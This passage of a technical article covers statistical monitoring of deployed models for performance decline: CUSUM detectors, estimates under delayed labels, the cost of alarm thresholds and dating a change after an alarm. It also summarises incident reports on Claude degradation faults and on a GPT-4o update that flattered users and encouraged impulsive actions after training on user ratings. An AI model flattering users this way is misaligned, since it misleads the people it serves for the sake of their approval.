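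In simulations where the decline was greatest among high-risk patients, detection generally came later when clinicians trusted the model more, because they left fewer of those patients untreated. With high trust, a CUSUM that used reweighting had no power to detect the change, even with the exact treatment probabilities, while the new CUSUM still had some power. When the decline affected low-risk patients as much as high-risk ones, trust made little difference, since most low-risk patients remained untreated.

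Feng and colleagues also state that ignoring treatment can considerably delay detection of a change in the overall error rate. Their supporting simulation instead shows that the unadjusted monitor raised far too many false alarms after clinicians began to follow the model more closely. Together with the readmission study, this result suggests that ignoring treatment makes alarms unreliable in both directions.

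The conditions for monitoring only untreated patients can also fail. In one simulation, clinicians began to rely more on a risk factor missing from the monitor's data. When this change coincided with the decline in the model's performance, the chance of detection fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues also applied the CUSUM to records of 2,434 surgical patients and a model that predicted nausea after anaesthesia. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020. By then the department had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery. The alarm is plausible, but nobody knows when the decline began, so the detection delay can't be calculated.

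### Interim estimates for pending cases

The auditor can count cases without labels provisionally instead of ignoring them. Prati and de Faria do this with the model's calibrated probabilities. Calibrated means that among payments given an 8% probability of fraud, about 8 in 100 are fraudulent. If the model approves such a payment, it counts as 0.08 of a missed fraud and 0.92 of a correct approval. The true label replaces these fractions if it arrives, and otherwise they stay.

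For the error rate, the mistake in this estimate is

share of pending cases × (their true error rate − their average predicted error).

Perfect calibration would make the second factor zero on average, but the calibration comes from labels that have already arrived, so it can be out of date. Suppose labels take 30 days to arrive, the auditor averages over the last 50 days, and the error rate doubled from 10% to 20% exactly 30 days ago. If the change affected only which answers are right, the predicted error for the pending cases is still 10%. Those cases make up 60% of the window, so the estimate is 10% when the true average is 16%.

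On the simulated credit stream, interim estimates reduced the bias in recall from −43 points to about +1 and varied much less between runs than reweighting did. They worked even when the delay was so long that nearly every case left the window before its label arrived. However, the stream didn't change over time and the probabilities were the true ones plus a little noise, so this test couldn't show what happens when calibration becomes outdated.

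The results were worse when a label's delay depended on its value. When some labels were also hidden, recall was still overestimated by 9 points. When every label eventually arrived, recall calculated from the available labels was almost unbiased, but using the interim estimates raised the bias to between 5 and 6 points.

Results were mixed on two streams of real data, one of card payments and the other of network connections, some of which were attacks. Prati and de Faria simulated both the delays and the missing labels. The table shows the average bias in percentage points.

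| Data and measure | Available labels only | With interim estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, no delay: recall | −43 | −1 |
| Card fraud, with delay: recall | −42 | −14 |
| Network attacks, with delay: recall | −25 | −0.4 |
| Network attacks, with delay: specificity | +3 | −7 |
| Network attacks, with delay: precision | 0 | −9 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. The available labels already gave a correct estimate of it, because the auditor checked a random tenth of the flagged cases. Adding interim estimates made the precision estimate less accurate. In one run on the network data without delay, they gave flagged cases with hidden labels an average attack probability of 86%, but 96% of those cases were attacks. An owner should therefore use interim estimates only for measures that the available labels distort, and check their calibration on randomly selected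 cases.

These estimates need calibrated probabilities rather than the model's raw scores. On the card data, raw scores gave an estimated F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.95 when the true value was 0.01. This happened because the model had flagged all the hidden payments, and its raw scores naturally matched those flags. On flight data, the result of each flight became known after its scheduled duration, which averaged 132 minutes. Raw scores gave an estimated accuracy 9 points higher than the available labels did, and the model was overconfident by about the same amount. After calibration, the two accuracy figures differed by less than 2 points.

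These experiments measured bias at the end of a stream. They didn't measure how soon a detector using interim estimates would raise an alarm, or how often it would raise a false one.

### Prediction-powered methods with late labels

Prediction-powered methods use true labels to correct predicted errors. Their proofs hold only if the auditor knows each case's probability of being labelled and compares each label with the prediction for the same case.

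These proofs still hold when some labels are hidden, provided the probability of seeing each label is known. A lender who sees the labels for all approved applicants and a random 10% of rejected ones can use probabilities of 1 and 0.1. Good guesses at the labels then make the estimate less noisy than reweighting alone. With prediction-powered bets, however, the 10% probability would limit the stake on every applicant, including the approved ones.

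Delays that depend on the true label are a greater problem. Even if the auditor selects ten cases a day at random, the labels that arrive within 30 days are not a random sample of that day's ten. The auditor has to wait until all ten labels are due.

The safe solution is therefore for the auditor to hold all of a day's cases, including the unlabelled ones, until that day's labels arrive, and then process them in their original order. Every bet has the same payoff as with immediate labels, so the limit on false alarms still holds, but the alarm comes later by the full label delay. The table uses the earlier first-order figures for a 1% label budget.

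| Label delay | Labels alone | With a perfect error predictor | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 21 days | 14 days | 33% |
| 30 days | 51 days | 44 days | 14% |
| 90 days | 111 days | 104 days | 6% |

Even a perfect error predictor saves only seven days, and that saving matters less as the wait grows. The relative gain from collecting more labels shrinks for the same reason.

Processing the unlabelled cases immediately and adding the corrections later would break the guarantee. In the earlier example, the error predictor flags 16% of cases when the true error rate is 10%. With the largest stake allowed at a 1% label budget, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.6 a day until the corrections arrive. The wealth would pass the threshold of one million after about 23 days, so the auditor would raise a false alarm a week before seeing the first label.

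Correcting today's predictions with last month's labels assumes that the predictor's bias hasn't changed. In the running example, the predictor normally flags 9% of cases when the true error rate is 10%, so the old correction adds 1 percentage point. The table shows what happens in the first 30 days after three different changes.

| Change | Cases flagged | Estimate with old correction | True error rate |
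|---|---|---|---|
| More errors, and the predictor still catches three quarters of them | 16.5% | 17.5% | 20% |
| More errors, none of which the predictor flags | 9% | 10% | 20% |
| More false flags, but no more errors | 16.5% | 17.5% | 10% |

The old correction gives a useful early warning of the first change. It doesn't detect the second change, which is typical of a concept shift, until the new labels arrive. The third change looks exactly like the first, so the auditor can't limit false alarms by choosing a higher threshold. Until the new labels arrive, this estimate has the same weakness as PRODEM and other monitors that use no new labels.

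An auditor can investigate based on the early estimate while a second monitor uses the true labels as they arrive. For some tasks, experts can also judge a random sample of recent cases without waiting for the outcome. Ten such judgements a day would bring the detection time in the running example back to about 11 days, provided the experts are right. A fraud analyst who sees only the payment record may miss the same well-disguised frauds as the model, and those will come to light only when the customer complains.

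## What detection delay costs and where to set the alarm threshold

The owner of a monitored model has to decide how many false alarms to accept and how many labels to pay for. Both decisions depend on how much a day of undetected decline costs compared with a needless investigation.

### The cost of one decline

When the error rate in the running example doubles, the model makes 100 extra errors a day. If each costs the bank €20 in lost money, complaints and staff time, the harm is €2,000 a day, and it continues until someone repairs the model:

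cost of a decline = extra errors per day × harm per error × (days to the alarm + days from alarm to repair).

With 11 days to the alarm and 5 more to the repair, the decline costs €32,000. The repair time accounts for €10,000 of that, and no detector can shorten it. Repairing the model a day sooner saves as much as detecting the decline a day sooner and may be easier, for instance if the previous version is kept ready to switch back on. Late labels can cost more than slow detection or slow repair. Sethi and colleagues give a delay of one to six months for fraud labels, which would add between €60,000 and €360,000.

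A small rise in the error rate can cost more in total than a large one. A rise from 10% to 12% costs only €400 a day, but even the fastest detector takes 106 days to find it, so the loss before the alarm is about €42,000. If the error rate doubles instead, that loss is €22,000. The smaller rise loses more because daily harm shrinks in proportion to the rise, while the information in each label shrinks with the square of the rise, so the delay grows faster than the daily harm falls.

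A false alarm here costs €5,000, which covers staff time to investigate it and any needless rollback or retraining. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance Over Time*, warn that one false alarm per 100 observations can look acceptable in a short experiment but be far too many when each alarm forces someone to retrain the model or examine the data. They suggest one per 5,000 may be necessary. At ten labels a day, the first rate means a false alarm every ten days and costs about €180,000 a year, while the second costs €3,650 a year.

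### The best threshold

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, H the harm per day, r the number of changes per day, n the number of labels per day and I the information per day in nats. If the average run length is γ days, false alarms cost F/γ per day. The first-order bound puts the delay at ln(nγ)/I days, so the total cost per day is about

F/γ + r·H·ln(nγ)/I.

Repair time adds the same amount at every threshold, so it doesn't affect the choice. Lengthening γ by one day saves about F/γ² in false alarms and adds r·H/(I·γ) in delay. The two are equal, and the total is smallest, at

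γ = F·I / (r·H).

In the running example, ten labels a day give 0.444 nats per day. With one change a year, the best average run length is 5,000 × 0.444 × 365 / 2,000, or about 405 days. The formula then gives a delay of ln(4,050)/0.444, or about 19 days, and a loss of about €37,000 per change.

As before, the formula overstates the delay. A CUSUM given both error rates needs only 9 days at this setting, and the loss is about €18,000. The best average run length hardly changes, because the CUSUM's delay grows with γ at almost the same rate as the formula's. The table gives yearly costs for the CUSUM, excluding repair time.

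| Average run length | False alarms | Delay | Harm before the alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | €18,300 | 6.2 days | €12,400 | €30,600 |
| 405 days | €4,500 | 9.1 days | €18,200 | €22,700 |
| 1,000 days | €1,800 | 11.1 days | €22,200 | €24,000 |
| 3,000 days | €600 | 13.5 days | €27,100 | €27,700 |

The total cost changes slowly near its minimum. The average run length of 1,000 days used so far is two and a half times the best value but costs only 6% more, so rough guesses at F, H and r are good enough. Requiring very rare false alarms is a more expensive mistake than it looks, because no one is billed for the extra days of delay.

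At the best setting, the number of false alarms per real change is 1/(rγ) = H/(F·I), which is 0.9 here. The frequency of changes cancels out. An owner with these costs should expect nearly as many false alarms as real ones, and that ratio alone doesn't justify raising the threshold.

Ackerman and colleagues ask whether a detector with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a delay of 7 batches is better than one with a 3% chance and a delay of 10 batches. Their batches hold 20 cases, which is two days of labels in the running example. The second detector reduces the expected cost of false alarms by 2% of €5,000, or €100, but it detects a real change six days later, which costs €12,000 at €2,000 a day. The first is better unless the chance of a real change is below about 1%.

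The formula fails when the harm is very large. At €100,000 a day, the threshold it gives would produce a false alarm every eight days, an interval shorter than the detection delay it predicts. An owner in that position needs more labels rather than a lower threshold.

### What an extra label is worth

Doubling the labels to 20 a day doubles the information and the best average run length, which rises to 810 days. The delay given by the formula falls from 19 days to 11. The next table again uses the CUSUM's delays, with the best threshold for each label budget.

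| Labels per day | Best average run length | Delay | Yearly cost | Saving per extra label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 405 days | 9.1 days | €22,700 | |
| 20 | 810 days | 6.1 days | €14,400 | €2.28 |
| 40 | 1,620 days | 3.8 days | €8,800 | €0.78 |

Going from 10 to 20 labels a day takes 3,650 extra labels a year and saves about €8,300, an average of €2.28 per extra label. The eleventh daily label is worth about €3.60, and each further one is worth less. If a label costs €2, the owner should buy about 15 a day.

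The value of a label depends mainly on how often the model declines and how much harm each decline does. If the model declined once every five years instead of once a year, the ten extra labels a day would be worth only about 65 cents each. The owner can value an error predictor the same way, since each day it cuts from the delay saves €2,000 per decline.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes a sudden change. If the error rate instead rises gradually, by a tenth of a percentage point a day, both the harm and the evidence start near zero. By a similar first-order calculation, the labels contain enough evidence only after about 80 days, when the error rate has reached 18%. The loss by then is about €64,000, compared with €37,000 for the sudden doubling.

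It also assumes a single monitor. An owner who runs 30 independent monitors, each with an average run length of 405 days, would get a false alarm about every two weeks, at a cost of €135,000 a year. Monitors are usually not independent, however. One fault in a shared data feed can set off ten at once, and a single investigation then deals with all ten, so charging €5,000 for each alarm overstates the cost.

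Staff may also stop taking alarms seriously. If they dismiss half of the alarms and restart the detector each time, they will need two alarms on average before they respond to a real decline. In the running example, this would double the delay to 18 days and cost another €18,000 per decline. The formula treats staff's response as fixed, but how many alarms people tolerate before they start to ignore them depends on the workplace.

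### Four accounts of real declines

Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of complaints that their language model systems had got worse. None gives an error rate or a financial loss, but three give dates clear enough to show how long each fault lasted.

| Fault | Began | First sign | Recognised | Repaired | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Claude requests | 5 August 2025 | user reports, early August | investigation opened in late August | 4 September | 30 |
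| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | user reports soon after | not stated | 7 April | 34 |
| Lost reasoning history in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | not dated | after more than a week | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to be brief in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | not dated | in a wider set of tests | 20 April | 4 |
| Flattery by GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | within about two days | 27 April | 28–29 April | 5 |

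The first issue in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* was a routing error that sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests, and the company couldn't distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some people had a much larger share of their requests misrouted than the overall figure suggests. The company fixed the error on 4 September, but the fix didn't reach all of its own platforms until the 16th.

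Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into code. Anthropic reversed the change responsible on 2 September. The other was a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next word. It affected Haiku 3.5. Anthropic suspected it also affected Sonnet 4 but could never reproduce it there, and removed the change from that model as a precaution.

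The company's checks missed the three faults partly because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer could still pass. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look contradictory. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change.

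A fault that affects 0.8% of cases is hard to find with random checks. In the running example, it would raise the error rate from 10% to at most 10.7%, and a CUSUM designed for that rise would take about half a year to detect it. A fault that affects 16% of cases could raise the rate to 24%, which a CUSUM designed for that rise would detect in five or six days. These figures apply only to the running example, since nobody has published a test of such a detector on Anthropic's data.

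Complaints are also a poor detector. Willison's blog post *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* notes that reports of worsening models often turn out to be unfounded. It also quotes an early notice in which Anthropic said that one model, Opus 4.1, was degraded for 56.5 hours. Other models were affected for longer, and Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the whole episode as resolved only on 17 September.

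Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a second wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. In the first, the company deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times, although its own tests had shown that this slightly reduced intelligence. It reversed the decision when users objected. Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models, so whether this change counts as a fault depends on whether one is judging the model or the product.

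The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, as well as use by the company's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers who tried to reproduce it. When the company later repeated its automated code review on the faulty change, with the code from all the relevant projects, the newer model Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. This result is evidence that checks before release can be improved, but it doesn't show the same for monitoring after release.

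The third change was an instruction to the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. During the investigation, one evaluation in a wider set showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction. The account doesn't give the share of users that any of the three changes affected.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The release was complete on Friday 25 April, and OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday, three days after the release began. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but neither account gives the number who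 received flattering answers.

In this case, no evaluation before release measured flattery. The offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluations and user tests and released the update. More labels of the same kind would not have helped, because approval from users was part of the problem. OpenAI suspects that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the signal that had limited flattery. It calls this an early assessment and believes that several changes acted together.

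The fourth account, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), describes a case with no clear fault. Tibo wrote it with the team behind Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Public complaints grew in the weeks around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025, although the team saw nothing wrong in its own use or its main product metrics. A group of engineers spent a working week only on possible causes. The wider effort included removing more than 60 software switches, reviewing over 100 code changes and sorting more than 100 user reports a day.

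They found several small problems, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Repeatedly summarising long conversations also made answers worse, and users were doing this more often. Tibo reports no conclusive large issue that would explain a steady decline. The complaints may have come from these small effects, from more complicated use, or partly from chance.

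An investigation like this costs far more than €5,000. If a false alarm in the running example occupied five engineers for a week at €1,000 a day each, F would be €25,000. The best average run length would then rise from 405 days to about 2,000, but the CUSUM's delay would rise only from 9 days to 13.

### Dating the change after an alarm

The owner can't tell from an alarm alone how many past predictions to review. For a CUSUM, the simplest estimate is that the change came just after the score was last zero. In the ten labels worked by hand earlier, that gives label 3. This is a single guess, and a review that relies on it may start too late.

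Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, instead compute a set of plausible dates, which works with any detector that the auditor can also run on simulated data. When the old and new error rates are known, it works like this:

1. Take each label up to the alarm in turn as a candidate for the change-point.
2. Starting from the candidate, bet that the labels still follow the old error rate. Large winnings mean that the change came later.
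3. Going backwards from the label before the candidate, bet that the labels already follow the new rate. Large winnings mean that the change came earlier.
4. Keep the candidate if neither bet ever reached 2/(α·s), where s is the probability that the detector would have raised no alarm before that label if nothing had changed. The auditor estimates s by simulation.

If the detector raises no alarm before the change, the set contains the true change-point with probability at least 1 − α. Without that condition, no detector with a finite average run length can guarantee this, because it can raise a false alarm before the change. The factor s is needed because the guarantee applies only to runs with no alarm before the change.

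In the running example, suppose the error rate doubles on day 200 and the alarm comes on day 209. With an average run length of 405 days, s is about 0.61 on day 200, so for α = 10% the limit is about 33. Each right prediction multiplies the first bet by 0.90/0.80 = 1.125, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.5, so thirty right predictions in a row after a candidate date would rule it out. At average rates, the first bet takes about 95 labels from before the change to reach the limit, and the second takes about 79 from after it. The plausible dates would run from roughly day 190 to day 208.

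The owner would then review about 19 days of predictions, or 19,000, instead of all 209,000 since launch. At €1 each, the review costs about as much as the harm done before the alarm, so the cost calculation should include it.

In simulations, the set was often about as long as the detection delay. When the mean of a bell-shaped variable rose by one standard deviation, a CUSUM took about 13 observations to raise an alarm, and the set held about 12. The set contained the true change-point in 94% to 95% of runs, above the target of 90%. Setting the limits by simulation shortened the set to between 9 and 10 observations and still met the target. In other tests, an older method designed for CUSUM gave sets of similar length, but they contained the change-point in only 77% to 84% of runs. The set can be much longer when less is known about the data. In one test where the auditor knew only a range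 for the old mean and very little about the new distribution, the delay was about 10 observations and the set held about 24.

Only the earliest plausible date matters for a review, so Saha and Ramdas (2026) also construct one-sided sets in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*. Using only the first bet halves the limit, and in the running example the review could start about two days later. A set based on the second bet gives the latest plausible date. The owner can retrain the model on data from after that date with reasonable confidence that the data come from the new conditions.

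This second method doesn't require the auditor to know anything about the old or new error rates. It ranks each label's score among the scores since the candidate date. If the change happened on that date, all these scores come from the same conditions and every rank is equally likely, so a persistent pattern in the ranks is evidence for a different date. The method requires that the order of cases carry no information within each period, before and after the change.

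Saha and Ramdas also prove that the set stays short under certain conditions, but that result is of little use with right-or-wrong labels. The proof assumes that no two scores are equal, whereas most of an auditor's labels are zeros. Even if random numbers broke the ties, the sufficient condition for a set of bounded length would require a delay of many millions of labels for a rise from 10% to 20%. The set is still guaranteed to contain the change-point, but it might also contain most of the other dates.

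Both methods assume a single change from one stable condition to another. The faults of August 2025 overlapped and grew, so a single date would have described them badly. If the owner records every release, a range of plausible dates can still narrow down which release caused the change. Once an engineer finds that release, the record shows exactly when the change happened.
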